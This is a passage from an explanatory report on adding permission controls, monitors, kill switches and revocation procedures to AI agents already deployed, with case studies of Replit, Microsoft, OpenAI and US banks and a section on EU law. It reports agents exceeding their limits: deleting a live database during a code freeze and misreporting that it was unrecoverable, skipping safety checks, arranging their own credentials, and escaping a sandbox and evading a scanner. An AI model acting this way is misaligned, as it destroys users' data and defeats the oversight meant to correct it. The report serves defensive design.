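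An agent may have dangerous access even if it commits no violations in ordinary runs. Zhou and Zhang point out that a normal run may leave excessive permissions unused. They recommend counting blocked attempts, executed violations and wrongly rejected plans separately, and measuring which unauthorised effects remain possible. Scripts can test for these effects without waiting for the model to attempt them.

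The scripts need testing too. Wu disabled each rule in turn and checked that the past incident it guarded against then went undetected. If the shop turns off its refund limit in the test copy and the test still passes, either the test is faulty or another control is blocking the refund.

False denials need to be counted separately because even a low error rate per call adds up over a long task. The time a check takes to run can understate the total delay. In a benchmark, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds per request, and 11 milliseconds or less for 99% of requests, but an approval step may take hours.

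Zhang and colleagues include failed attempts when they count tokens, because an agent that stops early appears to use few tokens. They also record separately whether a run ended normally and whether it solved the task. After a retrofit, a rise in abnormal endings suggests that the agent or harness is mishandling refusals. If runs end normally but leave the task unsolved, that suggests the agent has no permitted way to complete it.

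Each case that returns to an employee takes staff time. In the illustration above, the agent completes 62 fewer tasks per 1,000, which would take an employee just over six hours at six minutes each. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends tracking reviewers' workload, the length of their queue and the rate of unnecessary reviews, to catch overload before approval becomes a formality. The shop should also decide before the test whether a correct handover counts as a success, because the two success rates could not be compared if the definition changed later.

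### Enforcing for a few customers, then for all

PayPal introduces new limits through pilots, each with an end date and its own switch that can be set to off, observe-only or enforcing. Users typically get a warning email at 90% of a spending limit before the gateway blocks them at 100%. The agent gets no such warning about a refund limit, but the shop can tell its support staff which refusals to expect.

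The shop should assign the new rules by customer rather than by individual call, so that nobody's treatment changes within a conversation. If the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day and 5% come under the new rules, that group grows by 50 tasks a day. Because the comparison group is much larger, about 610 tasks under the new rules are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 75%, which takes 12 or 13 days. If a forbidden refund gets through, the shop should stop the trial immediately, without waiting for statistical significance.

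A partial rollout gives only partial protection. An attacker can keep opening accounts until one falls under the old rules, so a security control's partial rollout should be short.

Google tested each phase on small groups, trained local support staff and then widened the rollout. Within a year of starting automatic migration, it had moved more than half of its computers. At first it moved a device only after the logs showed that the device's programs would still work. But new devices still started on the old network, and users could keep creating programs that depended on it. Google therefore began restricting all devices by default, one site at a time, and granted exceptions to people whose work still needed the old access.

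Many of these exceptions lasted longer than planned. *BeyondCorp and the long tail of Zero Trust* (Gonçalves, O'Malley and colleagues, 2023) reports that management support declined after the early success, that Google shut down the data analysis it had used to find incompatible programs, and that the number of people with exceptions grew. The paper recommends that every exception expire unless somebody renews it, and that a named team support it. In a later phase, users could opt out temporarily if they described the work that the new system prevented. Their descriptions revealed tasks that the project team had not known about.

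For the refund agent, an exception might let one employee's sessions use `run_sql` until the end of the month. If the log shows that nobody used the exception, it can lapse without discussion.

### A way back that keeps the old access closed

When a new release causes failures, engineers usually return to the previous one. Joyner, McCune and colleagues warn in *Design for Recovery* that this can reopen a security hole that the new release had closed. Forbidding all rollbacks is also risky, because the new release may contain a serious fault. They describe compromises such as a list of banned versions or a minimum security version that every release must meet.

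Suppose the scoped tokens for `issue_refund` stop working. Reinstalling the old tool with its administrator key would restore refunds, but it would also give the agent access to every order again. A safer fallback keeps `read_order` available and has employees handle all refunds. The last step in the move to scoped tokens is to replace the administrator key. This also means that if somebody reinstalls an old version of the tool by mistake, the key stored in it no longer works.

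The shop also has to decide what happens if the control fails. PayPal rejects requests when its access check is unavailable, but lets them continue when only the measurement service fails. If a policy update fails to load, the gateway keeps using the last working version. This keeps the service running, but any new restriction in the failed update doesn't take effect. PayPal's system therefore shows administrators both the version they saved and the version it is enforcing.

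### Work in progress

A running agent may have work in progress that started under the old rules and will finish under the new ones. For example, an email may be waiting in a queue, or an employee may have approved a refund that the harness has not yet sent. The agent may also have started sub-agents, which handle parts of its task and often inherit its access.

A harness that checks permissions only at the start of a task misses policy changes made after that. The operator should store the policy version with each queued action and approval, and check the action against the current policy just before it runs. For example, suppose a shop approves a £180 refund for a coffee machine on Monday, when the limit for refunds without a photo is £200. If the shop lowers that limit to £100 before the refund runs on Tuesday, Monday's approval should no longer be enough.

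Separate limits for sub-agents can add up to more than the task allows. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who wants one item and an agent that delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each with permission to buy one. Each obeys its own limit, but together they buy two. A shared record prevents this if each sub-agent must reserve the purchase before making it and the system checks the record and makes the reservation in a single step.

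Retries need similar care. Many payment services use a request's identifier to detect and ignore duplicates, but after a timeout an agent may split a £180 refund into two of £90 with different identifiers. If the original request had gone through, the customer would be refunded twice. This is another reason to limit the total refund per order in the payment system.

### Revocation and safe stopping

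The effect of withdrawing a permission depends on how far an action has progressed.

| State of the action | Effect of revocation | What else the shop must do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet requested | Blocks it | Revoke the sub-agents' access too |
| Waiting in the shop's queue | Blocks it only if the queue checks again | Cancel it or repeat the check |
| Sent to another service | May have no effect | Ask the service to cancel |
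| Outcome unknown after a timeout | Blocks a retry | Find out whether the action happened |
| Completed | None | Correct the result where possible |

The shop should keep the amount of a timed-out refund reserved until it knows the outcome, because releasing it could allow a second payment. The shop may be able to recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot take back an email that a stranger has read. Data that the agent copied into its memory before the revocation stays there until somebody removes it.

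For a routine change, the shop can let current sessions finish. PayPal does this when it updates the proxy that carries live voice calls. The old copy accepts no new calls and stays on for up to an hour while existing calls, which last up to 30 minutes, finish. PayPal reports more than ten such updates without a dropped call.

An agent under an attacker's control has to stop sooner. Simply ending its process may leave emails in the queue and valid tokens with its sub-agents. A safer order is:

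1. Stop accepting new tasks.
2. Refuse every new call that pays, sends or changes anything.
3. Revoke the tokens of the agent and all its sub-agents, and hold the queues.
4. Compare the log with the payment and email systems to find actions with unknown outcomes.
5. Give employees the open cases, with a list of what the agent has already done.

The first three steps should take seconds, so software has to carry them out together. Some banks have built kill switches for their agents with a similar aim. Joyner and colleagues recommend releasing emergency changes through the normal system at its maximum speed rather than through a separate emergency system, because untested emergency procedures tend to fail. The shop could follow this advice by using the same switch for planned maintenance, which would test it regularly.

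The agent also needs to stop when a safety check becomes unavailable. Microsoft had instructed its agent to complete five checks before shutting down a virtual machine. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled an earlier case in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut the machine down. If the harness had required the results of all five checks before running the shutdown call, the machine would have stayed on until a person could look at it.

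## What organisations have added to agents already in use

In an October 2026 survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Of those surveyed, 70% said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier.

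Many of these organisations also seem to lack the records that a retrofit depends on. While 84% claimed to know how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Three quarters had experienced at least one AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that an agent had read data it shouldn't have or started an action nobody had approved.

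Only about a quarter of respondents said that one of their two main controls was an explicit definition of what an agent may do, fewer than chose any other control. Respondents could name only two controls, so the others may still have such rules. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice president at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely do, because nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow.

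The article doesn't state who commissioned the survey, but Nandakumara is the only expert it quotes, so Illumio is the likely sponsor. Illumio sells software that restricts connections between computer systems, so it would benefit if more companies limited their agents from outside. The answers are also self-reported, and "issue or warning sign" is a broad category.

Replit, Microsoft, OpenAI and several US banks have tightened controls on their agents after deployment. Public accounts describe the controls in far more detail than the results.

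### Replit

Replit sells a service in which an agent writes and runs software for customers. In July 2025, the agent deleted a customer's production database, which holds a live application's data. The customer, Jason Lemkin, had a code freeze in place, so the agent was supposed to change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used one database for preview, testing and production at the time, so the write access that the agent needed for testing also covered the live data.

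The agent told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). The application was only a demonstration, but heise online reports that he lost about 100 hours of working time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without risking their code. In the statement that Tom's Hardware quotes, Masad said that the company had started to roll out the separate databases and was still working on the planning mode.

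Replit's later documentation confirms that customers received a separate production database, which opens as read-only in the company's database tool. The read-only setting applies to a person browsing live data, so it is not evidence about the agent's own permissions.

Separating the databases is a much firmer control than the code freeze, which the agent could evidently ignore. If the agent's credentials work only on the development database, it cannot delete live data even if it ignores its instructions. This should restrict its useful work only slightly, because it can still create, change and delete tables in the development copy. Somebody then has to transfer the finished changes to production, and that step needs its own check.

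### Microsoft

Microsoft describes several failures of its Azure SRE Agent, none of which involved an attacker. The agent shut down a virtual machine after completing only three of five safety checks, and it saved a customer's secret in its memory. In an early test, when its GitHub credential expired, it arranged a new login for itself, bypassing the harness that was supposed to supply its credentials. In another case, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it sent a test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

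Microsoft traced much of the problem to its original design, in which the harness, tools, credentials and model-written code shared one machine. It then rebuilt the agent with the controls outside the environment where the agent works. The controls were at different stages when Microsoft described them.

| Failure | Control | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent arranged its own login | A proxy outside the sandbox holds the real credentials | In use |
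| The agent sent an image to an outside service | The sandbox blocks network connections by default | In use |
| The agent saved a secret in memory | Software removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them | Internal pilot |
| The agent shut down a machine without all the checks | A person approves every change, and the system blocks deletions | In use |
| The same shutdown | An automatic guard lets low-risk changes run without approval | Under development |

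Each agent's sandbox is a small virtual machine. Microsoft chose this over a container because containers share the core of the host's operating system. Inside the sandbox, the agent can still install packages, start programs and inspect files.

Microsoft's proxy, like the credential broker in Claude Code, lets programs such as Git log in as usual without holding the real credential. Each credential the proxy adds is valid for one tool call, one destination and one operation. Microsoft didn't rewrite the tools, so the model can keep using familiar commands, but the company had to rebuild much of the software around them.

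The proxy would not have prevented the memory incident, because the secret was part of the data the agent was investigating. The note never to use the secret came too late, because the model had already read it. The secret had also reached an investigation summary, and nobody had listed the summary or the memory as places to check when replacing passwords. Filtering tool results addresses this kind of leak, but only for secrets the filter recognises, and the filter was still in an internal pilot. Older copies need the kind of memory clean-up described earlier, and the customer has to replace the secret.

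For the virtual machine, Microsoft now lets the agent read freely but requires a person to approve every change. This is a firm control, but every change has to wait for approval. The approval step also has to cover every route to a change, because the shutdown in the original incident went through one that the approval policy did not check.

The planned guard would assess the operation, its target, and the evidence supporting it. The agent could then restart a disposable test machine, but a shutdown with a missing safety check would wait for a person. This would let the agent do more work alone, but it would replace a fixed rule with a judgement about risk. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design.

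Microsoft also now uses each person's role to decide which tools, credentials and memories are available in their session, and whether they may change shared memory. Previously, a user with few permissions could teach a shared agent something that later influenced an administrator's session.

Microsoft explains why it added each control but gives no figures on incidents, completed tasks or delays before and after the changes. Its account is therefore more useful for understanding the work involved than for judging how much safer or slower the agent became.

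### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. A limited group of staff had monitored access to the model when it began to take actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not revealed.

In one evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions. It spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and published the result.

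OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The sandbox had seemed stronger than it was, partly because no earlier model had kept trying to escape for long enough. An operator who switches to a more persistent model may find that its own controls are also weaker than they seemed.

In a second case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, the model took deliberate steps to avoid the scanner and described them openly in its messages to the user. Individual steps could look acceptable even though the whole sequence was not.

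OpenAI paused access and made four changes before restoring it to a limited group:

- It turned the incidents into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, because its models had become worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the model should continue.
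- It made it easier for users to inspect a long session and see where the monitor had intervened.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports, without giving numbers, that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions and that reviewers judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It also points out that the model did not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, partly because OpenAI could not reconstruct the environment perfectly. The original incidents had also guided the design of the safeguards, which would probably perform less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

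The low-severity examples also deserve some caution. In one, the model issued a command that would have ended every program it was allowed to stop on that machine. The monitor missed the action, and the damage was small only because the command happened to time out before it took effect.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. It says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since tuned the system to interrupt users less often. It does not report the number of sessions or the share of pauses that were false alarms, so it is unknown how much useful work was lost to the pauses.

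### US banks

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several large and mid-sized US banks then set up teams as a precaution to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. They tightened the controls on agents they had built themselves and already used in areas such as payments and wealth management.

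This account comes from a November 2026 Reuters report, which Hindustan Times published in English and cash.ch's *Insider* published in a shorter German version. The report relies on unnamed sources, and the evidence is stronger for some of the controls than for others.

| Control | Sources | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Limit which of the bank's systems an agent can reach, and separate agents from critical systems | Four | In progress |
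| Manage agents within the bank's existing system for identities and access | Two | In progress |
| Restrict agents' credentials and isolate test systems from daily operations | Two | In progress |
| Limit how long an agent can work, and keep passwords and records out of its reach | One | In progress |
| Build kill switches, and detect agents that use an employee's credentials | Four | Under review |
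| Prepare backup processes in case an agent has to stop | One | Under test |

Some of these controls existed before July, and the banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. The banks have therefore mostly tightened ordinary access controls instead of inventing new ones for agents.

Time limits, the least familiar of these controls, restrict how many attempts an agent can make before somebody looks at its work. This matters if a model needs an hour of repeated attempts to find a weakness. One source said that banks also limit how much work an agent can do, to reduce both its cost and the potential damage. However, a legitimate task may need longer than the limit allows, and the report does not show how often that happens.

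A kill switch has to disconnect the agent from other systems and find the processes it has started. Using it can interrupt business, so banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. A backup makes the switch more useful because staff may hesitate to stop an agent if there is no other way to do its work.

The banks also want records of what each agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved it, and they keep these records where the agent cannot change them. Good records help an investigation, but somebody still has to notice the problem. Zack Korman, who heads Embroidery, a company that sells AI security products, says in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs and still did not catch its agents. He too has a commercial interest in this argument.

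The report contains no measured results. The banks have had no incidents since they introduced the new controls, but they had none before either, so this cannot show that the controls work.

### Which results would be convincing

The evidence an operator needs depends on the control. Replit can check its database separation by trying to delete live data with the agent's credentials. If the attempts fail on every route, the company doesn't have to wait for incident statistics. Microsoft can test its network block in the same way, and the banks can test their restricted credentials.

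OpenAI's monitor is different because it catches only some misbehaviour, so its value has to be expressed as a rate, which requires a number of cases. "Several weeks" does not give that number, and could cover 300 sessions or 30,000. If the sessions were independent, a clean record over 300 would still leave room for a failure rate of about 1%, while one over 30,000 would leave room for only about 0.01%.

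Neither kind of evidence shows how the changes affected the agents' usefulness. To show this, each organisation would have to report how many ordinary tasks its agent completed before and after the change, and how much work returned to staff. None of these accounts makes this comparison.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

Organisations that restrict an agent already in use can draw on *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, official guidance that CISA and its partners released on 1 May 2026. The guidance is general and creates no legal duty.

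Much of the guidance concerns the design of new systems, but several recommendations apply to agents already in service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn against checking permissions only when an agent is first deployed or started. In one of their scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains all of the procurement agent's access, and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert.

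The agencies recommend checking identity and permission for every request instead. They also advise operators to:

- compare their register of approved agents with the agents that are actually running, and refuse access to any that are missing from the register
- restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly
- reduce its autonomy again if evaluations show failures
- prevent it from changing its own permissions or writing to the logs
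- let designers or operators, and never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

For a shop with a refund agent, the third recommendation could mean having employees handle all refunds above £20 after the agent makes a series of mistakes, then raising the limit again as its results improve. The agencies expect operators to be able to increase or reduce an agent's autonomy throughout its life, so a retrofit is part of normal operation and doesn't imply that the first design failed.

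The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is far stricter than current practice. Many agents at US banks would not qualify because they handle payments and other sensitive work. Adding controls would not change that, so the advice supports withdrawing these agents from such tasks. But the guidance also allows for agents near riskier work, recommending human approval for high-impact actions. It is therefore not entirely clear how strictly the agencies mean the limit.

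The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the parent organisation of the Australian centre, repeated the advice in August after another incident with an agent. It added that individuals should also avoid giving agents broad access or decision-making authority.

### The EU AI Act and older systems

The EU AI Act creates legal duties and treats systems already in service differently from new ones. Its main requirements apply to high-risk systems and cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

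The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. For high-risk AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

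Article 111 exempts many older systems. In the original wording, which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, a high-risk system on sale or in use before 2 August 2026 comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The duties were due to begin on that date. The exemption is meant to let existing systems continue when the duties start, so the cut-off presumably moves to the new dates. A recruitment agent that enters service in early 2027 would then be exempt until its design changes significantly.

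The exemption does not cover the Act's prohibitions, which apply to old and new systems alike. Under the original wording, providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change the systems. Parts of the EU's large-scale IT systems that entered service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 111* shows.

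The shop's refund agent probably falls outside these rules because ordinary refunds are not among the high-risk fields, so the shop can restrict it without considering Article 111.

### Could a new control end the exemption?

For a high-risk agent, the answer depends on what counts as a significant change. *Recital 177* of the Act, which explains the exemption, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines that as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The amendments to Article 3 in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) do not change this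 definition.

The definition is hard to apply to older agents. An agent deployed before the duties began has probably never had a conformity assessment, so there is no list of planned changes to compare a new control with. The definition also covers changes that affect compliance, not only those that worsen it, so on a literal reading a control that improves human oversight could meet it. That would be a strange result for a law that requires human oversight, and a regulator may well reject it, but the wording does not exclude it.

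Take a recruitment agent that ranks job applications. The following readings are interpretations of the text, not settled law.

| Retrofit | What changes | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| A read-only database account | The agent's access, but not its rankings | Unlikely |
| A recruiter confirms every rejection | Human oversight improves | Unlikely in spirit, unclear in wording |
| The agent loses its notes on earlier applicants | The rankings may become more or less accurate | Possible |
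| Further training of the model | Accuracy and behaviour may both change | More likely |
| The agent also starts to assess current employees | The purpose | Yes, but this is an extension and not a control |

Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system also becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk, and takes on the duties of the company that built it. The amended article requires the original provider to give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

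These rules could discourage an operator from making a large safety improvement to an exempt agent, because doing nothing preserves the exemption. Smaller controls outside the model, such as narrower credentials and limits inside existing tools, carry less legal risk and are often the ones that disturb a trained model least. An operator who adds one should keep the test results from before and after the change. If the recruitment agent ranks the same applications identically under its read-only account, the operator has good evidence that the agent's purpose and accuracy have not changed.
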